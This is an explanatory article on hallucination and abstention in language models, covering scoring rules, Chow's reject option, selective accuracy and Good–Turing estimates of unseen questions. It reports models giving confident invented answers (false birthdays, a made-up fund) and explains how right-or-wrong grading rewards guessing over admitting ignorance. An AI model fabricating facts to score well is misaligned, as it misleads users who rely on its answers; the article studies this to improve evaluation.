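# When language models should abstain on rare facts, and how unseen questions limit selective accuracy

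## Rare facts, abstention and the scoring of answers

People sometimes ask language models about facts that their training text never contained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of how a model can respond in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

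Three attempts with one model are too few to measure how often this happens, but newer systems do it too. In November 2025 the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three gave specific but wrong answers, including an invented investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

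DeepSeek-V3 could have replied that it did not know, since the question included the words "if you know". Whether a model does better by abstaining depends on how the test scores wrong answers and abstentions. How well any model can do on a whole test also depends on how many of the questions are like this one.

### Base models, hallucination and abstention

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the result a *base model*. If a user types "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will probably continue with a date, because a date follows such words in ordinary text. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model how to behave, for instance by rewarding the replies that people prefer. Developers can try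 to teach it to say "I don't know" at this stage. The chatbot in the birthday test had been through both stages.

The model's three dates for Kalai's birthday were *hallucinations*, plausible false statements that a model gives as answers. A misspelt word is an error but not a hallucination, because nobody would take it for a fact. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any output that has no support in the training data, which would include even a correct guess at Kalai's birthday. Hallucinations can cause real harm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 over a legal filing that contained invented court cases.

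*Abstention* is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that a model should not answer directly, also accept "I am not sure" and "I can't say". A model may also say that it cannot answer and then guess anyway, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classes as partial abstention. That survey also covers several reasons to abstain that have little to do with rare facts, such as an ambiguous question or a helpful answer that could be dangerous. The birthday question is simpler because it is clear and has exactly one right answer, which the model either has or lacks. Each response is then correct, an error or an abstention.

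### How to score a model that may decline

Suppose a model faces 100 birthday questions. It answers 80 of them, gets 76 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 20.

Its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct, is 76 out of 80, or 95%. Its ordinary accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is 76%. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also use coverage, but instead of selective accuracy they report selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, which is 5% in this example.

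Selective accuracy and coverage are each of little use alone. On a 100-question test, a model could answer only the question it is most confident about, get it right, and have a selective accuracy of 100% with a coverage of 1%. If it abstains on every question, its coverage is zero and its selective accuracy is undefined because it gave no answers.

*Expected utility* puts answers and abstentions on one scale. It is the average score that a policy can expect under a stated scoring rule, where a policy is any way of deciding which questions to answer and how. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention one half. The score for abstaining is the *abstention reward*, *t*. The model above scores 76 points for its correct answers and 10 for its abstentions, an average of 0.86. A uniform guess among *m* possible answers is right with probability 1/*m*, which is called *chance*.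 For birthdays, chance is 1/365. If the model guessed on the 20 questions it abstained on, it would expect about 0.05 more correct answers in total, and its average score would drop to roughly 0.76.

Set the abstention reward to zero and the order flips. Abstaining now earns an average of 0.76 and guessing 0.7605. The guesser comes out ahead by one extra correct answer in every 1,825 questions, and gives 364 false birthdays to get it. (The order flips where the abstention reward equals the probability that the guess is right, which is the scoring rule's threshold.)

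*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a finding by Kalai and his co-authors that most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score, as it can for a student in an exam without negative marking. Adding "if you know" to a question is not enough, because it invites abstention without stating the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question itself how errors and abstentions are scored, and they call such questions *open rubric*.

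A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns to possible answers agree with the frequencies in the distribution it learned from. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Because a language model can word one answer in many ways, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put the same question to a model many times, count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Over all the questions where that share is 70%, a calibrated model's most common answer should be right 70% of the time. They found that base models were remarkably close to calibrated on question answering when they replied directly, and that post-training by reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

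Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, as Kalai and Vempala point out, but she doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 for a stranger's birthday is also calibrated, but if it names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

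### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

Models that invent birthdays rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and apply in new sentences. Kalai and Vempala give the similar example that 572 is smaller than 120,523. A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can work this out even if no text has ever made that comparison.

An *arbitrary fact*, such as a birthday, is one that a learner cannot infer from the other facts in its training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives an example with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", but if each picture is labelled with the pet's birthday instead, the algorithm will keep making errors however advanced it is.

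Models also make mistakes on facts that follow a pattern, but a better model can fix these. Asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably, according to Kalai and colleagues. If Kalai's birthday was absent from the training text, however, even a better model trained on the same text could not have worked it out.

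Little about a country indicates which city is its capital, but models rarely get capitals wrong because the training text states each one many times. They are just as reliable on Einstein's birthday. They are less reliable on the birthday of someone who appears in the training text only in a single obituary, although that date is no more arbitrary than Einstein's.

Kalai and Vempala give some reasons to expect that even a web-scale collection will contain facts that appear only once. Developers try to remove duplicate documents from training text, and public records such as meeting notes are full of unremarkable details that appear nowhere else. In many kinds of data, the share of items that occur exactly once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows, so adding more text does not eliminate one-off facts.

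### A million birthdays

Counting rare facts requires distinguishing questions from their repetitions. Each distinct question is a *question type*, and each occurrence of it in the data is a *token* of that type. A question about Einstein's birthday that occurs fifty times is one type with fifty tokens. (Engineers also use "token" for the fragments of words that a model reads.) *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, makes the same distinction between the set of statements in a body of text and the text itself, repeats included. The theory also assumes a single wording for each fact, so that a rephrased question does not count as a new type.

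Suppose a model's training data consist of 1,000,000 question-and-answer pairs, each giving a named person's correct birthday. Leaving aside 29 February, there are 365 possible answers, and nothing else about a person helps predict the date. People who appear only once account for 200,000 of the pairs. The other 800,000 pairs concern people who appear at least twice, so there are at most 400,000 such people, and the data cover at most 600,000 distinct questions.

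The *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Here it is 200,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2. Kalai and colleagues use the same proportion in an example where 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once.

After training, new questions come from the same source, and the same people come up as often as before. The probability that the next question is about someone who does not appear in the million pairs is roughly 0.2. This probability is called the *missing mass*, *M*.

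The missing mass *M* is a share of questions, not of people, so it can be small even when the data omit most of humanity, provided that hardly anyone asks about the people left out. The 200,000 people who appear once are not part of it, since the data contain their birthdays and a learner with a good memory will get them right. The missing mass and the fraction of sampled items that occur exactly once both come to one fifth because the Good–Turing estimate uses that fraction to estimate the missing mass. Later sections justify the one fifth.

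If the facts are arbitrary, no policy can answer questions absent from the training data better than a random guess would on average, so the missing mass caps any policy's expected score. Abstaining is the best response to those questions whenever it earns more than a random guess.

This claim is about an ideal learner in a stylized world. The learner forgets nothing and can tell a question it has seen from one it has not. The training data contain no errors, and each person's birthday is equally likely to be any date, independent of everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues also call the setting of their own theorem on arbitrary facts stylized. Unlike the ideal learner, a chatbot in use may forget a birthday it has read, but it may also be able to search the web for one it has not read.

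## When abstaining scores more than guessing

Suppose a model is asked one question. A correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and "I don't know" always scores the abstention reward *t*. The answer the model considers most likely has probability *p* of being right, so giving it has an expected score of *p*. Any less likely answer has a lower expected score.

The model should therefore answer if *p* is greater than *t* and abstain if *p* is less than *t*. (If they are equal, it makes no difference.) With *t* at 0.75, a model that is 80% sure should answer, but one that is 60% sure should abstain, even though its answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

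Exams more often deduct points for errors than award them for blanks. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Answering therefore scores more than abstaining on average when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). So an error penalty of *L* leads to the same decisions as an abstention reward of *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

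The two systems also rank policies in the same order over a whole test, because subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts rewards to penalties. A correct answer still scores 1, an abstention drops from *t* to 0, and an error drops from 0 to −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*. The model with 76 correct answers, 4 errors and 20 abstentions averaged 0.86 when abstaining earned one half. With an error penalty of 1, it averages 0.72, which is (0.86 − 0.5)/0.5.

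Here is what four penalties mean for a model that is 80% sure of its answer:

| Error penalty *L* | Equivalent abstention reward *t* | Expected score for answering under the penalty (abstaining scores 0) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues use these four pairs in their 2026 paper. In their 2025 preprint, they give the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. Their formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3 at that threshold, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. In the 2026 paper, they mostly describe the scoring by its abstention reward because this makes the incentive easier to see. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

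The rule assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right only half the time, it will answer at *t* = 0.75 and score 0.5 on average, when abstaining would have scored 0.75.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow developed the rule for machines that read characters, which could reject a character instead of identifying it. In his 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, he assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both in his 1977 collection, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

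Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule for a machine that sorts observations into two classes. The machine rejects an observation when the more probable class has a probability below a threshold *t*, and the best *t* depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections. They keep *t* at or above one half because the more probable class always has at least that probability, so a lower threshold would reject nothing.

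The rule is the same in terms of losses. If a correct answer loses nothing and an error loses 1 point, an abstention that scores *t* loses 1 − *t*. A model should abstain when its probability of error is greater than 1 − *t*, because answering would then lose more on average than abstaining.

Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often such a machine rejects. Each observation it rejects would have a probability of error above 1 − *t* if the machine had to decide. So if its error rate without rejections is *e*, it rejects at most a fraction *e*/(1 − *t*) of all observations. The same argument works for any number of possible answers. For example, if a model has accurate probabilities and would get 10% of questions wrong by answering everything, it will abstain on at most 40% of them at *t* = 0.75. At *t* = 0.9 the limit rises to 100%.

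Later researchers, including Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, studied this choice under the name *selective classification*. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, apply it to scientific claims and define a selective classifier as two functions. One picks an answer, and the other outputs 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. The average of the second function is the coverage. The aim is to minimize errors among the answers given while keeping coverage at a chosen level.

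Selective classification leads to a threshold, as Chow's approach does, but it starts from coverage instead of penalties. If a user wants answers to 80 questions out of 100, the model should answer the 80 on which its best answer is most probable. If that probability is 0.60 for the 80th question and 0.58 for the next, the model makes the same choices as it would with an abstention reward of 0.59.

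### Guessing at a fact the model has never seen

If an arbitrary fact was absent from the training data and has *m* equally likely answers, any guess has an expected score of 1/*m*, so abstaining is better when *t* is greater than 1/*m*.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with a 1/*m* chance of being correct then has an expected score of 1/*m* − *L*(*m* − 1)/*m*. This is below zero when *L* is greater than 1/(*m* − 1), so abstaining has the higher expected score above that penalty.

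| Question | Possible answers *m* | Abstain if *t* exceeds | Abstain if *L* exceeds | Expected score of a guess when *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 365 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | −0.99 |
| Four choices | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Even a penalty of one hundredth of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing a birthday lose points on average, while guessing on a true-or-false question loses points only if the penalty is more than a full point. Kalai and colleagues discuss a recent measure called *net score*, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Under net score, a model that invents birthdays loses nearly a point per question on average, while one that flips a coin on true-or-false questions averages zero.

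Kalai and colleagues list several exams for people that penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and others that used to, including the American SAT, AP and GRE. Suppose a five-choice question gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. A student who guesses at random gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point the other four fifths, so guessing averages zero points, the same as leaving the question blank.

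A student who can rule out one of the five choices should guess. She has a one in four chance of being right, so her expected score is 1/4 − 3/16, or 1/16 of a point. The examiners would have to raise the penalty above a third of a point to discourage her as well.

### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining

If abstentions and errors both score zero, the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this (Observation 1) for any beliefs the test-taker may have, even if some answers seem much more likely than others.

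"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls a grader *binary* if it gives every response either 0 or 1, gives at least one response 1, and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker knows the possible responses and that the grader is binary, but not which responses score 1. Its beliefs are a probability distribution over the binary graders it might face. Observation 1 in the paper states that, whatever that distribution is, abstaining never has the highest expected score.

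The proof starts from the fact that every binary grader gives 1 to some response other than an abstention. The test-taker can therefore be certain that at least one answer is right. The probability that at least one is right cannot exceed the sum of the answers' separate probabilities of being right, so those probabilities add up to at least 1. Kalai and colleagues assume a finite number of possible responses, so at least one answer must have a probability above zero. That probability is the answer's expected score, so it is higher than the expected score of abstaining, which is zero.

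The 2025 preprint rightly calls the proof trivial, but the result matters because most popular benchmarks use this kind of grading. It also applies to models that can search the web, because when a search fails to find an answer, a guess still has some chance of being right and "I don't know" still scores zero.

Observation 1 does not apply when a test accepts an abstention as the right answer. One question in BBQ, a test for social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know", so abstaining scores 1.

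Observation 1 also doesn't apply to a test that gives a small reward for abstaining, but the reward changes behaviour only on questions where the model's best answer has a probability of being correct that is lower than the reward. A reward of 0.01 makes abstaining the better choice on an unseen birthday. It changes nothing on a four-choice question, because even a random guess has an expected score of 0.25.

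### Can one number capture the value of not answering?

The rule works for any *t* but does not set *t*, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong birthday does no harm in a pub quiz, but in a hospital record it could lead a doctor to the wrong patient's file.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the value of a response is subjective and depends on the context. They note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much a lift can carry. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any *t* between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so one developer could build a model that answers when it is 10% sure, another could build one that abstains when it is 90% sure, and both would be following the guidelines.

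According to the 2025 preprint, a penalty might ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but this is impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. Open-rubric questions are fair even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary, because the model is given the penalty for an error. They help less in ordinary use, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering.

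Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, try to estimate the penalties for errors and refusals. They give each question its own error penalty *L*, and a penalty *C* for refusing a question that has an answer, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* and refusing scores −*C*, so the model should answer if *p* is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*).

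If *C* is zero, this is the same as the earlier rule. In their main experiments *C* is 2, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 when the error penalty is 9, and from 0.75 to 0.25 when the penalty is 3. If the penalty is 2 or less, the model should always answer.

To set the error penalties, Lei and colleagues show language models four questions at a time and ask which failure would have the most serious consequences and which the least. They fit a statistical model to these choices, convert the results into penalties, and check some of them against human judgments. These comparisons can establish that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong sum in a practice exercise, but not how many correct sums would make up for one wrong dose. The threshold depends on that number, which comes from the researchers' choice of how to convert rankings into points.

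Even with the second penalty, a single question needs only one threshold, as long as all its wrong answers are equally bad. If a correct answer is worth *c*, an abstention *a* and an error *w*, with *c* greater than *w*, the model should answer when *p* is greater than (*a* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*). Using the same threshold for questions with different stakes causes problems.

One wrong answer to a question can be worse than another. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that endorsing an unsupported scientific claim is worse than rejecting a sound one, since the first mistake could mean recommending a treatment that does not work. Suppose a false endorsement scores −9, a false rejection −1, a correct verdict 1, and abstaining 0. A model that is 80% sure a claim is true should abstain, because endorsing it has an expected score of −1 and rejecting it −0.6. If the model is 80% sure the claim is false,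 it should reject it, for an expected score of 0.6. Under this scoring, the model should be more than 90% sure a claim is true before endorsing it, but only more than 50% sure it is false before rejecting it.

A model can also give a partial answer instead of a full answer or an abstention. For example, a model that cannot give the exact date of Kalai's birthday might still correctly place it in autumn. Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting every response into correct, wrong or abstaining is a simplification, which they call a "false trichotomy".

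For a birthday the model has never seen, most of these difficulties do not affect the decision. The chance of a correct guess is so small that users want the model to abstain whether they value an honest "I don't know" at 0.01 or 0.9. A large penalty for refusing can change this. If refusing loses 2 points, as in the main experiments of Lei and colleagues, guessing a random date is better unless an error loses more than about 2.01. But it is hard to see why a missing birthday would harm anyone as much as a false one, since someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

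## How unseen questions limit expected score and selective accuracy

Abstaining on a single unseen birthday beats guessing unless the reward for abstaining is tiny. The best possible average score on a whole test also depends on how many of the questions are unseen, and a short calculation gives it exactly if the facts are arbitrary.

In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, each question has a list of possible answers, and a separate uniform random draw for each question decides which one is correct. Training and test questions come from the same fixed distribution, in which some questions are more common than others. The lists may differ in length, but the arithmetic is simpler if every question has *m* possible answers, as every birthday question has 365.

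The training data may also contain "I don't know" replies. These contain no information about the correct answer, so Kalai and colleagues count a question as answered only if at least one training example gives its answer. For such data, the missing mass *M* must include every question whose answer never appeared, even if the question did.

The policy can be anything from a lookup table to a language model of any size, and it may make random choices. It can use only the training data and the test question, so it cannot, for example, search the web.

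### Drawing the answers after training

Suppose a developer trains a model on the million birthdays, and a user then asks for the birthday of a woman who isn't in the training data. The model's reply depends on that data and perhaps some random choices. Neither carries any information about her birthday, because it was drawn separately. So the reply is as likely to be correct as it would be if her birthday were drawn at random after the model had replied.

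To prove their theorem on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues imagine picking the answers to the unseen questions only after training is over, which they call "the key trick". The same trick works just as well for analyzing a policy's score.

Whichever date the model names, the later draw matches it with probability 1/*m*. Answering an unseen question therefore has an expected score of 1/*m*, and abstaining scores *t*. A model that sometimes answers and sometimes abstains gets an average of the two, which cannot be higher than the larger one. On a question it has seen, no policy can score more than 1. Seen questions have a total probability of 1 − *M* and unseen ones a total probability of *M*, so for every policy

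expected score ≤ (1 − *M*) + *M* × max(*t*, 1/*m*),

where max(*t*, 1/*m*) is the larger of *t* and 1/*m*.

For the million birthdays, *M* is about 0.2. If abstaining scores 0.5, the limit on expected score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90. A bigger model or longer training on the same data would not raise this limit.

The limit holds for each set of training data, using that set's *M*. A different million pairs would leave out different people and give a slightly different *M*. The average limit over all the sets of pairs the source might have produced has the same form, with the average *M* in place of *M*. A developer rarely knows *M* and has to estimate it from the training data.

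The bound follows from the model of Kalai and colleagues, but no published theorem appears to state it in exactly this form. Their theorem on arbitrary facts concerns how often a language model hallucinates and does not include rewards for abstaining.

### A close relative that must always answer

The nearest published result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, one of a family of results about what learners can achieve on average when every pattern of answers is equally likely. *Reformulation of the No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Entangled Data Sets* (Sharma, Cerezo and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about quantum computers, but it starts from a version for ordinary ones. In this version, a learner receives the correct outputs for *n* out of *d* equally common inputs, each with *m* possible outputs. Averaged over all ways of assigning outputs to inputs, the learner's error rate is at least (1 − 1/*m*)(1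 − *n*/*d*).

Since the inputs are equally common, the missing mass is 1 − *n*/*d*. If the data give the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000, the error rate is at least 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%. This is the same limit as before with the abstention reward set to zero. The bound on expected score also allows abstention and questions that are not equally common.

Sharma and colleagues also give a case where the answers are not independent. If there are as many outputs as inputs and no two inputs share an output, the error rate can fall to 1 − (*n* + 1)/*d*. Suppose ten employees have one locker each, out of ten, and a learner knows the lockers of eight employees. A guess about either of the other two is right half the time, so the learner can expect one error across all ten employees. If each employee had instead picked a locker at random, with sharing allowed, knowing eight employees' lockers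 would not help with the other two, and the error rate would be 18%. Birthdays are like the second case, since any number of people can share one.

### A lookup table reaches the limit

If *t* is greater than 1/*m*, a policy reaches the limit by memorizing every answer in the training data and abstaining on all other questions. It scores 1 on each seen question and *t* on each of the rest. If *M* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.5, its average score is 0.90.

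Kalai and colleagues describe a system much like this in their 2025 preprint. It has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to anything that neither can handle. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. If all the facts are arbitrary and the database contains every answer in the training data, no system can achieve a higher expected score than such a database.

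A policy that memorizes the same answers but guesses on the unseen questions averages 0.8 + 0.2/365, or about 0.80, which is about 0.1 less per question than the policy that abstains on them. At this abstention reward, matching the higher score without abstaining would require enough new training data to halve the missing mass, from 0.2 to about 0.1.

When the scoring rule penalizes errors instead of rewarding abstentions, the abstainer averages exactly 1 − *M*, here 0.8, whatever the penalty, because it makes no errors and its abstentions score zero. The guesser's average depends heavily on the penalty and drops to about 0.60 when the penalty is 1.

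Guessing scores higher than abstaining when the probability of guessing correctly is higher than the abstention reward. On a test of four-choice questions with the same missing mass of 0.2 and an abstention reward of 0.2, the abstainer scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84. The guesser gets a quarter of the unseen questions right and scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.85. The guesser now reaches the limit, although 15% of its answers are wrong and the abstainer gives no wrong answers.

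### The limit is an average over unknown answers

A lucky guesser's actual score can be higher than the limit. For three strangers, there are 365³, or about 48.6 million, equally likely combinations of birthdays. Any three dates a model names are all correct in exactly one combination and all wrong in about 48.2 million. Averaged over all the combinations, one date in 365 is right, whichever dates the model names.

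*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) makes the same point with an example about porridge. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only what happened on previous mornings. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts. Every prediction method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today therefore has the same average error, one half, as predicting the opposite.

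Lucky guesses make little difference on a large test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions ask for the birthdays of 200 different people, none of which appear in the training data, and the guesser answers the other 800 correctly. It has a 42% chance of guessing at least one birthday right, which would bring its accuracy to 80.1% or more, slightly above the limit for a test that gives no points for abstaining. But if each abstention earns half a point, the guesser must get more than 100 of the 200 birthdays right to beat the abstainer, which has a negligible chance of happening.

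Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute some researchers' claim that the no-free-lunch theorems prove all learning algorithms equally good. The claim relies on treating all possible worlds as equally likely, which they argue is unmotivated and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They are right about learning in general, but the assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays. The bound on expected score therefore applies only to the extent that the facts are arbitrary, and it overstates the achievable score if the model forgets some of what it has read.

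Researchers also disagree about which questions to count. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, thought it more natural to measure a learner's error only on cases outside the training data, while most learning theorists include all cases. On Wolpert's measure, the birthday guesser has an error rate of 99.7%, however many birthdays it has memorized. Over all questions, its error rate is 99.7% times *M*, or about 19.9%. Wolpert's measure isolates the guessing, but a user who asks about both famous and obscure people will see an error rate closer to 19.9%.

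### How accurate can the answers be at a given coverage?

If a developer fixes the coverage *κ* in advance, the model should answer the questions it is most sure of. If several questions tie at the cut-off, it can answer a random share of them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that no strategy does better, and that the best strategy has the same form when the developer sets a maximum error rate instead.

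With arbitrary facts and a perfect memory, the model's answers to seen questions are always correct, and its answers to unseen questions are wrong with probability 1 − 1/*m*. It should therefore answer the seen questions first. As long as *κ* is no more than 1 − *M*, it can answer only seen questions and achieve a selective accuracy of 1.

For higher coverage, it has to guess on a share *κ* − (1 − *M*) of all questions, and it gets 1/*m* of those right. The highest selective accuracy it can expect is then

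[(1 − *M*) + (*κ* − 1 + *M*)/*m*] / *κ*.

In the birthday example, a model with a coverage of 0.9 answers all the seen questions and half of the unseen ones. The unseen questions all tie at the cut-off, so it makes no difference which half the model answers. Franc and colleagues note that such ties usually have zero probability when the inputs are continuous measurements.

The table gives the best possible results for *M* = 0.2 and *m* = 365.

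| Coverage *κ* | Share of unseen questions answered | Selective accuracy | Average score at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | None | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Half | 0.889 | 0.85 |
| 1 | All | 0.801 | 0.80 |

The average score distinguishes the first two rows, but selective accuracy alone does not, even though the model in the first row abstains on three eighths of the questions it could have answered correctly. Terven and colleagues give a formula that connects the two measures. They subtract *t* from every score so that abstaining earns zero, and the average is then the coverage multiplied by selective accuracy minus *t*. Adding *t* back gives the last column. For a coverage of 0.9, the result is 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.889 − 0.5), or 0.85.

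The coverage that maximizes a model's average score depends on the abstention reward *t*. Raising coverage by one percentage point increases the average score by 0.01 × (1 − *t*) if the model has seen the additional questions, and changes it by 0.01 × (1/*m* − *t*) if it hasn't. If *t* is greater than 1/*m*, answering unseen questions lowers the score, so the score peaks at a coverage of 1 − *M*, where the seen questions run out. If *t* is less than 1/*m*, the score continues to rise until the model answers every question, as it did on the four-choice test.

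The errors also depend on how far a model goes beyond its data. *Innovation* gives a more general bound of this kind, for models that produce statements instead of answering questions. The expected probability that such a model produces a false statement is at least the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data, multiplied by 1 − *rK*/*U*. Here *U* is the number of possible statements absent from the data, *K* is a cap on how many of them are true, and *r* is a cap on how much likelier than average any one of them is to be true.

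For an unseen birthday, one of 365 equally likely dates is correct, so the multiplier is 364/365. If some dates were twice as likely as the average, it would still be 363/365. Small departures from a uniform distribution therefore barely change the multiplier when there are hundreds of possible answers. The bound is zero for a model that never goes beyond its data, as it is for the lookup table.

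### Perfect accuracy and what it costs in coverage

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study how many questions a learner can answer if it must be certain of making no errors. Their learner answers a question only if every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same answer. They prove that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage.

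The original argument assumes two possible answers per question, but it carries over to the 365 possible birthdays. A hypothesis about birthdays is a list that gives everyone a date. Any list with the right dates for the people in the training data fits those data, whatever dates it gives everyone else. The lists therefore agree only on the people in the data, so a model can be certain of perfect selective accuracy only up to a coverage of 1 − *M*, the share of questions about those people.

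If the data follow a pattern, the hypotheses can also agree on cases the learner has never seen. For example, if a straight line separates two kinds of points, every line that fits the training data may put a new point on the same side. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that such a learner can get useful coverage without any errors if the points come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, but not for every arrangement of points.

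Accepting some errors adds little coverage on arbitrary facts. With *M* at 0.2, a model that must be right 99% of the time when it answers can cover at most 81% of birthday questions, compared with 80% for one that must always be right. Lowering the requirement to 95% raises the limit to 84%. Each additional answer is almost certainly wrong, so the model reaches the error limit after only a few.

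The missing mass does not limit selective accuracy at low coverage. Even if 90% of questions are unseen, a model can abstain on those and answer the other 10% perfectly. Selective accuracy and coverage together can show how much of a test was about facts in the training data. If a model answers 90% of birthday questions and gets 95% of those right, at least 85% of the questions must have been about people in its training data, unless it was very lucky or looked the dates up.

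## Estimating the share of questions never seen

A developer can get a good estimate of the missing mass *M* from how often questions repeat in the training data. They cannot look up *M* directly, because it concerns questions whose answers the data lack.

Suppose a sample of ten examples contains question A five times, B twice, and C, D and E once each. If one example is removed at random, its question still occurs among the other nine if it was A or B, but not if it was C, D or E. In three cases out of ten, then, the removed question would be new to a learner who had seen only the other nine examples. The next question from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so the probability that it is new is roughly 0.3.

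This fraction, the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the sample size, is the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) mention removing one example as one of several ways to interpret it.

### From Enigma keys to animal species

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000). Each Enigma key included a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to reuse entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to use a sample of earlier picks to estimate the probability that an operator had already used the current, unknown entry.

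I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the theory with his permission in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), writing about animals instead of codes. If a sample of *N* animals includes *n*₁ species that occur exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about *n*₁/*N*. Good expected the method to work for literary vocabulary and chess openings too.

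### The estimate is almost right on average

Let the data be *N* independent draws from a source, and let *p* be the probability that any one draw produces a particular question. The question is absent from all *N* draws with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and if it is absent, it adds *p* to the missing mass. Summing over all possible questions gives

expected missing mass = Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*.

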